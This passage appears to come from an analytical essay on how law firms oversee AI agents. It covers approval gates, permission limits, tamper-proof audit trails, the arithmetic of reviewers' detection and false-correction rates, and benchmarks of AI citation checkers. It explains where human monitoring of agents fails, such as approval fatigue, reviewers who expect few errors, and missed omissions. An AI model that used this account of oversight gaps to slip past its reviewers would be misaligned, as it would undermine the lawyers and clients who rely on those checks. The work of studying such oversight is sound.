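The committee had already changed the text when the column appeared in July. The second draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), drops the duty to verify "any output". It would instead require lawyers to exercise professional judgment about "all aspects" of their use of technology, including inputs and outputs, and to verify authorities cited to a court, a client or another party. The new wording is easier to comply with in one way, because judgment can include deciding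 that something needs no check. But "all aspects" could also cover more of the agent's work than "any output" did.

*Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC’s June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals* (Morris, 2026), by a Los Angeles lawyer who broadly supports the amendments, is the best reply to the objection. Morris would limit the duty to the material aspects of the technology's use and make the amount of review depend on the risk, and rejects both "verify every word" and "review only the final output". The factors include how much the task matters, how freely the system can act, whether a lawyer can trace its sources, whether the result leaves the firm, and how bad a mistake would be. Firms would set limits on the agent in advance and require a person's approval before "material external communications, filings, advice, or irreversible actions".

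Under this approach, the lawyer in the running example might stop the agent three or four times instead of 200, at points where a mistake could do harm outside the firm. That answers most of the objection about cost. The approach is less effective against errors of omission. Morris recognises that an agent may leave out a decisive record, and the proposed wording covers material decisions as well as documents. But a lawyer often cannot tell whether a skipped search was material without running it. The standard is also vague, as standards built on a list of factors tend to be. A lawyer has to guess what a disciplinary body will later consider proportionate, when that body will know how the case turned out.

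None of this is in force. Mohebbi and Brewer explain that the amendments would change the official comments on the rules, not the rules themselves, and that any rule changes need the California Supreme Court's approval. In early December 2026, the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page listed the amendments as open for a third round of public comment until 12 January 2027.

### Delegation in England and Wales

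Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, solicitors in England and Wales who supervise others "remain accountable for the work carried out through them" and must supervise it effectively. The authority's review of its guidance on supervision followed *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*, a case about a law firm employee with no practising certificate who had been running a debt claim. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may conduct litigation. The High Court held in September 2025 that an employee without authorisation could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision.

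The Court of Appeal took a different view in 2026, allowing an unauthorised person to carry out litigation tasks on an authorised lawyer's behalf as long as the lawyer keeps responsibility for them and exercises real direction and control. How much control is enough depends on the circumstances. The lawyer must approve some tasks beforehand but can supervise routine ones more lightly.

The case was about human employees, so it applies to agents only by analogy. If the analogy holds, a solicitor could let an agent prepare a claim form without approving each step, but could not leave it to handle a hundred claims while contributing only the firm's name. The analogy is weakest on control. A solicitor can ask a junior employee why they took a step and use the answer to judge whether to trust them with the next one. An agent can also give a reason, but that reason may not describe how it reached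 the decision.

In 2025 the authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that relies heavily on AI to help businesses recover small debts. The firm's system takes a step only with the client's approval and cannot propose case law, a task the authority considered high-risk for hallucination. Named solicitors remain accountable. The client-approval requirement serves a different purpose from California's. A shopkeeper who approves a letter before claim can confirm the amount owed and agree to threaten a lawsuit, but is not equipped to notice a legal mistake.

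### Where the gates would go

To apply California's guidance and Morris's factors to the running example, one can ask who would see a mistake in each action the agent may take and whether the firm could reverse it.

| Agent's action | Can the firm reverse it? | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| Search a database of court decisions | Nothing to reverse | No gate, but a record of each search |
| Open a client's documents | No, once the agent has read them | Access to this case's files only |
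| Save a new draft | Yes | No gate, but the system keeps old versions |
| Change a hearing date in the firm's calendar | Yes, if somebody notices in time | Approval by a lawyer or trained assistant |
| Email the client | No | Approval by a lawyer who knows the case |
| File the brief | Only in part | Approval by the lawyer whose name is on it |

The calendar entry is easy to overlook because nothing leaves the firm. If the agent misreads an order and moves the hearing from the 3rd to the 13th, correcting the entry takes seconds, but nobody has a reason to check it until the lawyer has missed the hearing. Changes to records that other people rely on should therefore require approval even when they can be reversed. The approval request can be short, showing the old date, the new date and the order the agent took the new date from.

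For the email, the lawyer needs to see the full text, the attachments and every recipient. These should come from the email program, because the agent's own description ("summary to client") may leave out the error, such as opposing counsel's address in the copy line. The screen should also list the files the agent has opened during the job, so that the lawyer can notice if any belong to another client.

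The lawyer should see more before approving the filing, including the exact document that will go to the court, the case number, and a link from each citation to the passage that supports it. Seeing the searches the agent ran and the main cases it found but did not use would also help, because they give the lawyer some chance of noticing a missing authority, which the brief itself does not.

An approval should cover one version of a document and lapse if anything changes. The paralegal in *Del Biaggio* had checked an earlier draft, and the false quotations were in material that Floyd added later. Software can prevent this by computing a digital fingerprint of the approved version and blocking the filing of any version that does not match it.

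The firm must also decide what happens when no lawyer responds to a request for approval. Suppose the agent finishes a brief at 11.40 on Friday night and the brief is due at midnight. If the agent waits for approval, the brief will be late. If it files automatically after a set time, it files a brief that no lawyer has read, which California's guidance forbids. The better solution is to set the agent's deadline for Wednesday, so that a lawyer has time to review the brief and reject it if necessary.

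### What the audit trail has to hold

California's guidance calls for "appropriate monitoring and access controls" where agents can reach confidential files, but it does not list the records a firm should keep. Morris thinks firms should be able to audit consequential uses of AI and trace important statements to reliable sources, but opposes a general duty to keep every prompt or reconstruct every computational step.

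A useful test of a firm's records is whether it could use them to answer a complaint six months later. If the client says the email overstated the chances of winning, the firm needs the instruction it gave the agent, the software version, the documents and search results the agent had read, and the email as drafted and as sent. It also needs a record of who approved the email and when, what the screen showed, and any changes that person made. Without a record of the screen, the firm cannot prove what the lawyer was approving when they clicked "approve."

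The record should also include refusals and corrections. If a lawyer has approved 400 actions in a row and rejected none, either the agent is very good or the lawyer has stopped checking, and a reader cannot tell which from the approvals alone. The record should also show the limits in force at the time and who set them.

The agent must not be able to edit the record. The firm also has to protect the record, which holds the client's documents and the lawyer's reactions to them in one place. If a vendor stores the record, California's guidance on confidentiality applies to the vendor's copy. A more detailed record also contains more confidential material that someone could steal or demand in a lawsuit.

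### Approving each action or setting limits in advance

A firm can control an agent by approving its actions as they come up or by limiting beforehand what it can do. The firm might restrict the agent to one case's files, allow email only to the client's address, or give it no login for the court's filing system. These limits should be set through permissions. An instruction not to file anything is much weaker than giving the agent no means of filing, because the agent may misread the instruction or lose track of it during a long job.

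Approval works best for questions of content. A list of permitted addresses can't establish that an email gives the client the right advice, and only someone who has read a motion can notice that a summary of it promises too much. Approval fails when there are too many requests, since a lawyer who gets sixty prompts in an afternoon will soon be clicking through them. Experiments have begun to measure how well people review such prompts. Approval also covers only what the agent proposes, so if the agent never looks for a controlling decision, the lawyer gets no prompt about it.

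Limits apply at any hour and to every action, however many the agent takes. They also prevent harm that an approval would come too late to stop, such as the agent reading another client's file while drafting an otherwise acceptable email. They fail when nobody foresaw the problem. A rule that allows email only to the client's address doesn't help if the client shares an inbox with a business partner who is on the other side of the dispute. Limits also go out of date. California's guidance tells lawyers to reassess a system periodically because updates can change what it does. A restriction that suited an earlier version may not suit the current one.

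Tight limits can also cause errors. If the agent can open only the current case's folder, it may miss a letter filed under the client's earlier case and write a brief that gets the facts wrong. The lawyer who reads the brief may not know about the letter either.

The choice also affects who answers for a mistake. A lawyer who approves an email is plainly responsible for it, but a firm's managers or technical staff usually set the limits, and they may never have heard of the case. Morris would let individual lawyers rely on tools and controls their firm has approved unless there are warning signs, and hold managers responsible for choosing, configuring and monitoring them. That fits Rule 5.1 and seems fair to a junior lawyer who had no say in the settings. But when an agent does harm within its limits, the client may find that several people were involved and each acted reasonably, which is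 the situation a named lawyer's sign-off is supposed to prevent. A firm can reduce this problem by having a lawyer on each case approve the agent's permissions at the start and the email and the brief at the end, and by checking a sample of the actions in between.

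## How to tell whether a lawyer's review improves accuracy

An approval gate ensures that a lawyer sees an agent's work before it leaves the firm. To find out whether this makes the work more accurate, a researcher has to score the same AI output against a known answer, with and without the lawyer's review.

### The same drafts before and after review

Suppose a researcher has an agent write briefs opposing 100 motions that courts have already decided. A panel of experienced lawyers works out in advance which authorities control each dispute and what the evidence shows. Other lawyers review the agent's drafts with the time and tools they would have in practice. Scorers then use the panel's answers to mark both the original drafts and the reviewed versions, without knowing which they are reading. The difference between the two sets of marks is the effect of review.

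Researchers can save work by planting errors in correct drafts, because they then already know where the errors are. But planted errors can make reviewers look better at finding mistakes than they are. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, acknowledges this about its own experiment.

Many studies compare people who use AI with people who don't. That comparison can help a firm decide whether to buy the AI, but not whether to pay for review. Suppose a lawyer alone answers 80 per cent of legal questions correctly, an AI system alone answers 95 per cent correctly, and the lawyer reviewing the AI's answers gets 90 per cent right. Comparing the lawyer's results with and without AI would show a gain of ten percentage points, even though the review made the AI's answers five points less accurate.

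Those numbers are invented, but the pattern is common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The results vary widely, and in many of the experiments, people worked with AI in ways other than reviewing a finished output.

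The same researchers' 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, mostly covered older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the results. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46 standard deviations on average, but where the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. A lawyer's review is therefore more likely to help on tasks the lawyer does better than the agent, and there may be fewer of those tasks each year.

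One legal trial, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), reports all three figures. In it, 66 law students checked debt cases from Los Angeles in which a court had ruled for the debt buyer by default. The students decided whether each file met seven legal requirements, some of them with recommendations from an AI assistant that quoted the file. One requirement was that the debt buyer had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Unaided students judged this correctly 78 per cent of the time, and students reviewing the AI's recommendations did so 88 per cent of the time. The AI alone was correct 87 per cent of the time, so nearly all of the ten-point gain came from the AI.

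On six of the seven requirements, students reviewing the AI's work scored one to three points higher than the AI alone, and on the other they scored two points lower. These differences may be due to chance. The answer key may also be too inexact to measure differences this small, since the people who prepared it initially disagreed on the payment date about 12 per cent of the time.

### The arithmetic of review

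Let *e* be the AI's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects. The false correction rate, *f*, is the share of right outputs that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. The errors left after review are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer introduced:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

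Without review, the error rate is *e*. Review lowers it only when the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 per cent of an agent's wrong statements of law (the detection rate, *d*) and makes 3 per cent of its correct statements wrong (the false correction rate, *f*). If the agent gets 200 of 1,000 statements wrong, the reviewer corrects 120 of them but introduces 24 new errors among the other 800. That leaves 104 errors, so the error rate falls from 20 per cent to 10.4 per cent. If a better agent gets only 20 of 1,000 wrong, the same reviewer corrects 12 but introduces about 29 new errors, and the error rate rises from 2 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. This reviewer reduces errors only when the agent's error rate is above *f*/(*d* + *f*), which is about 4.8 per cent.

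The result depends heavily on how often the reviewer introduces errors into correct work. In this table, which also uses invented figures, the detection rate stays at 60 per cent.

| AI's error rate | After review, if *f* is 3% | After review, if *f* is 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 8.4% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 0.5% | 3.2% | 0.7% |

The formula works best for small units such as a citation or a statement of what a case decided. A whole brief is a poor unit, because a brief with one misquotation and a brief with ten would both count as wrong.

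In the Los Angeles study, the AI was wrong about the payment date requirement 13 per cent of the time, and students reviewing its answers were wrong 12 per cent of the time. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the AI's mistakes overall. If they caught half of its mistakes on this requirement, they must also have changed about 6 per cent of its right answers to wrong ones. The time limit may account for some of these changes, because the software recorded any requirement a student had not reached after ten minutes as satisfied.

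### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *d* and *f* as fixed, but both probably fall as the AI improves. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that when the items people were looking for were rare, they missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. If the reviewer's detection rate drops to 40 per cent with the better agent, and the false correction rate to 0.5 per cent, review reduces the error rate from 2 per cent to 1.7 per cent. The earlier figure of 3.7 per cent may therefore be too pessimistic, although this reviewer still misses most of the agent's errors.

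Merely believing that errors are rare can have a similar effect. Lijo had an AI reviewer check financial briefs, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. The reviewer let no wrong figures through when its instructions gave the true error rate. When the instructions put the rate at 3 per cent, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. The reviewer was software acting on stated costs, so lawyers may behave differently.

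Reviewers may also recognize correct text and leave it alone. A lawyer who looks up a quotation and finds it correct has no reason to change it, so *f* should be close to zero for quotations. It is probably higher for questions of judgment, such as how strongly a case supports an argument. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for signs of a problem. A reviewer who needs less evidence before making a change will catch more errors but also alter more correct text.

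Feedback may help reviewers get this balance right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten gave participants the right answers as they worked. When participants got this feedback and the AI also explained itself, the human and AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse. These comparisons are between different studies, so something other than feedback could explain the difference. Lawyers rarely get such feedback on their approvals. An opponent may expose a false citation, but hardly anyone will tell a lawyer that a sentence they deleted was correct.

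Errors also differ in severity. For *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rate the work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29 per cent of ratings were bad or catastrophic, including about 3 per cent that were catastrophic. In the hypothetical example where the reviewer corrects 12 errors and introduces 29, review would still reduce total harm if the corrected errors were on average more than about 2.5 times as harmful as the new ones. This could easily be true if the reviewer removes invented cases and the new errors are only slightly misleading summaries.

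### Appropriate reliance and the missing error rates

Researchers who study how people use machines use the term "appropriate reliance" for accepting a tool's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, matches lawyers' duties to parts of this idea. The duty to understand a tool's limits corresponds to calibration, which means trusting the tool as much as its abilities justify. The duty to match the amount of verification to the task and the tool requires knowing which tasks the tool does well. The duty to review before filing corresponds to the decision to accept or reject each output.

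Measuring appropriate reliance requires knowing both how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer catches incorrect output. The second rate is essentially *d*. The first is related to *f* but is not its exact opposite, because a lawyer who replaces one sound authority with another has rejected correct output without making the brief wrong.

Williams examined New York's court rules, policies, ethics guidance and training materials and found that they assume error rates nobody has measured. One course teaches lawyers to ask whether a tool has "a known error rate", and a bar association report advises legal aid organisations to include error rates among their measures of success. Yet the New York State Bar Association acknowledges that independent studies and benchmarks are not available. According to Williams, institutions rely instead on procedures such as training,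 checklists and small private trials. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, a lawyer filed hallucinated material despite their firm's written policy requiring independent verification of AI output.

Researchers have measured *e* for some tools, so Williams slightly overstates the gap in writing that no external body of evidence exists for any of these rates. Williams cites tests in which commercial legal research products gave incorrect or unsupported answers to 17 to 33 per cent of queries. But Opinion 512 cited those tests in 2024, and the products have changed since. The Los Angeles trial measured accuracy with and without review, but only for one narrow task. The evidence is much better for technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a fixed set of documents and lawyers can estimate its error rate from a sample.

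Even good figures on how well review catches one kind of error would not show how well it catches others. For example, the hardest error for citation-checking software to detect is a brief's misdescription of a real case, according to *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026).

### Finding omissions without redoing the work

Williams argues that reviewing an output cannot, even in principle, reveal what is missing from it, because nothing in the text points to the gap. To find an omission, Williams says, the reviewer must "redo the work the tool was meant to perform". That is true if the lawyer only reads the brief and opens the cases it cites. But to find a missing case, the lawyer has to repeat only the agent's search, not the writing.

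Sometimes a checklist is enough, because the law specifies what a document must contain. The Los Angeles students used one to look for missing evidence, such as proof of who had owned the debt. Those with AI help, who had at most ten minutes per case, rejected 82 per cent of the cases with a disqualifying defect, compared with 73 per cent for those without. There were only 11 such cases, and both groups caught only half of the six defects in the chain of ownership.

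A firm could use a separate AI system to look for omissions that no checklist covers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested 11 systems on 100 errors deliberately created in ten psychology papers, some of them made by deleting text, such as an explanation of how a key measure was calculated. The best system, a model from the first half of 2026, found 71 of the errors, and the 11 systems combined found 93. The seven that no system found were all omissions.

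This gives Williams's claim some support, and it suggests that adding more AI reviewers has limits. All 11 systems together still missed seven errors. If they had missed errors independently, the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would together have missed about seven, and the other eight systems would have found nearly all of those. The best system cost only about 30 cents a paper, but it made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 50 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. A lawyer would need some time to sort through that many comments on a brief.

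Checking can catch problems that another attempt at the same task would miss. In *Solving versus Verifying* (2026), researchers put contradictory facts into tax problems. An AI model asked to solve the problems did the calculations despite the contradictions and gave confident answers. When asked only to check the same facts, it reported the conflict.

A second search also gives a rough estimate of how many relevant decisions are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. Suppose the agent finds 12 relevant decisions, and a separate search that starts from the legal question instead of the brief finds ten, eight of which the agent also found. The agent seems to find about 80 per cent of relevant decisions, which implies a total of about 15. Together the searches found 14, so one more may be missing. The estimate will be too low if the searches tend to miss the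 same decisions, for example because both used the same keywords.

An independent search of this kind might take two hours for a brief that would take a lawyer 16 hours to write. It can plausibly find many omissions, but none of these experiments tested it on missing legal authority.

### The verification-value paradox

*The Verification-Value Paradox* (Yuvaraj, 2025) argues that the more efficient AI makes legal work, the more lawyers need to verify its output by hand, so the net value of AI is often negligible. Yuvaraj's commentary for general readers, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), presents this as a hypothesis and gives three reasons for it: AI models generate statements without establishing whether they are true, lawyers often cannot see how a model reached its answer, and lawyers must stand by the accuracy of what they produce.

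Here is how the hours might work out for the brief in the running example. The figures are invented.

| Task | Lawyer alone | Agent with full check | Agent with quick read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing the agent | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Searching for authorities | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Reading the authorities | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Writing | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Checking against the case file and correcting | 2 | 2.5 | 0.7 |
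| Total hours | 16 | 9 | 1.2 |

With a quick read, the agent appears to save almost 15 hours. A full check reduces the saving to seven hours. The paradox describes short research tasks more accurately. Suppose a lawyer could answer a narrow question in 90 minutes, and the agent's answer cites six cases. The lawyer would spend five minutes on instructions, an hour reading the cases at ten minutes each, and 25 minutes searching for others, so the agent would save no time.

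The strongest reply is that lawyers have to verify their work anyway. Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025) points out that they already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that editing a decent draft is faster than writing one. It also objects that Yuvaraj has no data on how long verification takes. In the table, the lawyer spends four hours reading authorities with or without the agent, so using AI does not add that time. A reader responded in a comment on the article that a lawyer can waste a long time looking for a case that does not exist, and also has to look for what the AI left out.

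GDPval has data on how long tasks and their review take, though not specifically for lawyers. Professionals reported needing an average of 404 minutes (6.7 hours) for a task, and graders took 109 minutes to assess a result. GPT-5's draft was not better than a professional's own work 61 per cent of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that if an expert reviewed every draft and redid the whole task in those cases, the average would fall only to 6 hours. Lijo notes that many flawed drafts may need much less than a full redo. If repairs took no time, the average would be 1.9 hours. The graders only had to judge which work was better, so a lawyer who has to vouch for a brief might need longer to review it.

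Lijo also gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the need for checking grows with efficiency. In Lijo's model, a reviewer keeps checking until further checking would take more time than it is expected to save. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to repair, and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. If the AI gets 10 per cent of drafts wrong, the reviewer should check each draft for about 12 minutes. If the error rate falls to 1 per cent, less than a minute is enough. In both cases, about 0.85 per cent of drafts still contain an error after review, so the better AI saves time without making the reviewed work more accurate.

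This result depends on the reviewer knowing the AI's error rate. A reviewer who believes the rate is 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent will also stop after less than a minute, and about 8.5 per cent of drafts will go out with an error.

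## Checking citations and quotations

A lawyer can measure an agent's error rate more easily for citations than for any other part of a brief, because most citation details can be checked against a database. Suppose the agent's brief quotes a sentence and attributes it to *Aves v. Shah*, 997 F.2d 762, 767 (10th Cir. 1993). According to the citation, the Tenth Circuit decided the case in 1993, the decision begins on page 762 of volume 997 of the Federal Reporter's second series, and the quoted sentence is on page 767. Lawyers call the second page number a pincite.

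### Five checks on one citation

The lawyer first has to open the decision itself to confirm that the case exists. A search result is not enough. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a fake case that appeared in two legal databases because a court opinion had cited it. A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, either. CourtListener, a free database of American decisions, had no match for about a tenth of the 27,949 citations that *Who Checks the Citations?* drew from federal appeal briefs. Most of the unmatched citations used numbers assigned by Westlaw or Lexis, the two main subscription services.

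The case name in a citation must match the volume and page. In one test, a ChatGPT model cited 995 F.2d 348 as *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas*, but the decision at that page is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The pincite must lead to the page that contains the cited passage, and any quotation must match the decision word for word. A trained assistant can make all these checks, and ordinary text-search software can compare the quotation with the decision's text if it has a copy.

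The fourth check, whether the case supports the claim, needs a lawyer's judgment. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that the answer depends on the jurisdiction, the date, the court, the stage of the case and the status of the source. For example, a sentence from a dissent may be real and accurately quoted, but it does not state the law.

The fifth check is whether the case is still good law. Subscription services list later decisions that overrule or criticise a case, so an assistant can find them. But a lawyer has to decide whether a later court rejected the point the brief relies on or a different one.

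### How often AI gets citations wrong

The 2024 tests of legal research products that Williams cites, published as *Hallucination-Free* (2025), are now out of date. LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) reports that error rates ranged from 17 per cent for Lexis+ AI to 33 per cent for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* notes that the study did not cover two newer products, Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, and there seems to be no independent error rate for either. In April 2026, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?*, but one brief is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

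Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems they had built to retrieve legal texts before answering. In the worst case, 48 per cent of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The best system, which used GPT-5, had such a claim in 20 per cent of its answers about the EU's data protection law and 8 per cent of those about Luxembourg's civil code.

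Only about 1.5 per cent of that system's individual claims about data protection were wrong or unsupported, but its answers averaged 18 claims each. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise an error rate of 1.5 per cent, while a critic could accurately report that 20 per cent of answers contained an error. The figures are probably approximate, because some of them are inconsistent. For the civil code, Das and colleagues report that 16.6 per cent of the best system's answers contained contradicted claims, but that only 8 per cent contained contradicted or unsupported claims.

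The citations produced by chatbots without a legal database have not become steadily more accurate. *Who Checks the Citations?* gave 92 drafting requests to eight generations of free ChatGPT models and looked up the more than 8,000 citations they produced. The share of citations that did not exist or had the wrong name fell from around 25 per cent with GPT-3.5 to 1.2 per cent with a GPT-4o model in mid-2024, then rose to 6.6 per cent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more lesser-known cases, which take longer to check.

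Models are much worse at recalling authorities than at checking them. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested whether 21 models could name the cases a court had relied on without searching for them. None scored above 7 out of 100, though even a good case counted as wrong if the court had not cited it. When the models only had to check a citation or case they were given, their scores ranged from about 40 to 96.

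An agent that searches can still go wrong if the search misses the right case. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* using passages from court opinions, blanking out the description of a cited case's holding (what the court decided). The models had to choose the right holding from a list or answer "none of these". For 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the right holding in the list with a similar one from another case, so "none of these" was the correct answer. Six text-generating models picked a wrong holding 38 to 86 per cent of the time. They included small current models such as GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the last of which had the lowest rate. Demir used low reasoning settings, so larger models given time to think may well do better. The result suggests that when a search misses the right case, the wrong one can end up in the brief, because the model uses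 the nearest case it has.

### What automated checkers find

*Who Checks the Citations?* also tested whether AI can find bad citations. Its benchmark, or standard set of test problems, has 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from briefs filed in federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used today's language models. The researchers put errors into half of these. The other 300 are AI-written statements of what a case decided, and only 42 of them were correct.

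The table shows the five types of error and the share of each that two AI agents found. One is the researchers' own agent, which ran on GPT-5 and could search CourtListener and the web. The other is Anthropic's Claude Code, running on its Opus 4.8 model.

| Type of error | Example | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | A volume of "Cal. Rptr. 4th", a series that does not exist | 100% | 94% |
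| Wrong case name | *Boone v. Vinson* instead of *Cinel v. Connick* | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong pincite | Page 511 instead of page 514 | 53% | 4% |
| Altered quotation | "resides within those exclusions" instead of "falls within those carve-outs" | 95% | 72% |
| Misstated holding | A ruling about particular rules, restated as one about any private policy | 83% | 66% |

The shares in the table are rates of recall, the share of all errors that a checker flags. Recall differs from a reviewer's detection rate because somebody still has to act on the flag. Precision is the share of a checker's flags that point to real errors. The GPT-5 agent had an overall recall of 84.4 per cent but a precision of only 40.8 per cent, so about six in ten of the passages it flagged were correct. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, gave a recall of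 82.8 per cent for an earlier version of the test.

The F1 score is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum, so it is high only if both are high. Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8 per cent, with a precision of 76.1 per cent and a recall of 62.8 per cent. The GPT-5 agent scored 55.0 per cent. But F1 weights precision and recall equally, and a lawyer should probably give more weight to recall, because a false alarm takes a few minutes to check, whereas a missed error may end up before a judge. The GPT-5 agent could therefore be the more useful checker despite its lower score.

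The poor results on pincites are partly due to missing data. About a fifth of the decisions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. Official page numbers often appear only in subscription services, so a firm that connects its checker to one should get better results. Cases missing from the free database also caused false alarms. The test included 132 correct citations that CourtListener could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66 per cent of them, the GPT-5 agent 25 per cent and Claude Code 11 per cent.

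More than a third of the errors that the GPT-5 agent missed were ones it never checked because it reached its limit of 30 steps. A lawyer who sees no flag might assume that the citation passed, so a checker should report which citations it verified and which it never reached, especially in long briefs. The excerpts had a median of two citations, but the longest brief in the collection had over 1,000.

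### Whether a real case supports the claim

A database lookup can catch invented cases, but many false citations are to real cases. Demir reports that in 933 of the 2,203 court matters on one public tracker, somebody cited a real authority for a claim it does not support.

The PARCEL benchmark tests whether AI detects this. Demir and Canbaz built it for *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) from 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court. It contains 3,396 one-line descriptions of those decisions, like the ones lawyers put in brackets after a citation. About a quarter are supported by the decision they describe, about half contradict it, and the rest contain something it does not mention. Seven models received the full text of each decision and had to sort the descriptions into these three groups.

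The most important result for a lawyer is the false entailment rate, the share of contradicted or unmentioned claims that a model accepts as supported. It ranged from 3.5 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash to 19.2 per cent for Llama 3.3. Across all seven models, the rate was 4.3 per cent for contradicted claims and 15.4 per cent for unmentioned ones. The models most often wrongly accepted claims that a decision had discussed a precedent that it did not discuss.

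The best result may overstate accuracy, because Demir and Canbaz used Gemini 3 Flash to collect the sample claims and apparently to write the synthetic ones. Some of the errors are harmless. For example, most models accepted a description of one appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The benchmark counts this as unsupported because the decision gave only the number of the statute, but the statute does cover that offence and many lawyers would have accepted the description too. Only eight of the 3,396 claims were misjudged by all seven models, so comparing several models' answers should catch many errors that one model would miss.

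Models miss far more citation errors when the wrong text is about the right subject. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, changed either the case or only the pincite (the page cited) in real citations, then gave 14 model configurations the text at the new location. They caught 93 to 100 per cent of the errors when the new case was unrelated. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37 to 61 per cent in court opinions and 52 to 83 per cent in briefs. A wrong page number is a small mistake, but it tests whether a model has checked the text for support or only recognised the topic.

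In one example, a passage quoted a rule about reading statements in context and cited a page about competition among Atlantic City's casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supplied a supporting sentence that was not on the page. About two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma studied included a false claim about what the page expressly stated. A lawyer who reads only the checker's explanation would find it convincing, so the software should show the page itself.

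A simple text search would have caught many of these errors. When GPT-5 accepted a wrong page for a passage containing a quotation, the quoted words were missing from the page 92 per cent of the time. However, a search would also flag quotations that a lawyer had properly shortened or altered with brackets. When Verma told the models to check for the quoted words, they caught more errors but also flagged more correct citations.

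None of these tests covers the fifth check. CourtListener does not record whether a decision is still good law, so a checker that relies on it could approve an accurate quotation from a case that a higher court has since overruled.

### A brief with 40 citations

Suppose the agent's brief has 40 citations, two of them false. The lawyer runs it through a checker that catches 83 per cent of false citations and is assumed to flag 10 per cent of correct ones by mistake. On average, the checker flags 1.66 of the two false citations (2 × 0.83) and 3.8 of the 38 correct ones (38 × 0.10). The lawyer therefore has five or six flags to check, about 70 per cent of which are false alarms.

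Reading the flagged cases at ten minutes each takes a little under an hour, compared with six hours and 40 minutes for all 40 cases. But if the checker misses errors independently, a lawyer who reads only the flagged cases has a 31 per cent chance (1 − 0.83²) of filing at least one false citation, even if the lawyer handles every flag correctly.

The next table applies measured results to the same brief. *Who Checks the Citations?* does not give false-alarm rates across all correct citations, but its figures allow an estimate. The benchmark has 1,107 wrong citations and 3,392 right ones. At its measured recall and precision, the GPT-5 agent would flag about 934 of the wrong ones and 1,356 of the right ones, a false-alarm rate of 40 per cent. This is approximate because some flags concern a quotation or a holding, so one citation can have several flags. The last two rows use Verma's results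 for briefs, and the recall is for wrong pincites.

| Checker | Recall | False-alarm rate | Flags to clear | False citations missed, out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed example | 83% | 10% | 5.5 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5 agent | 84% | about 40% | 17 | 0.31 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | about 6% | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83% | 12% | 6.2 | 0.35 |
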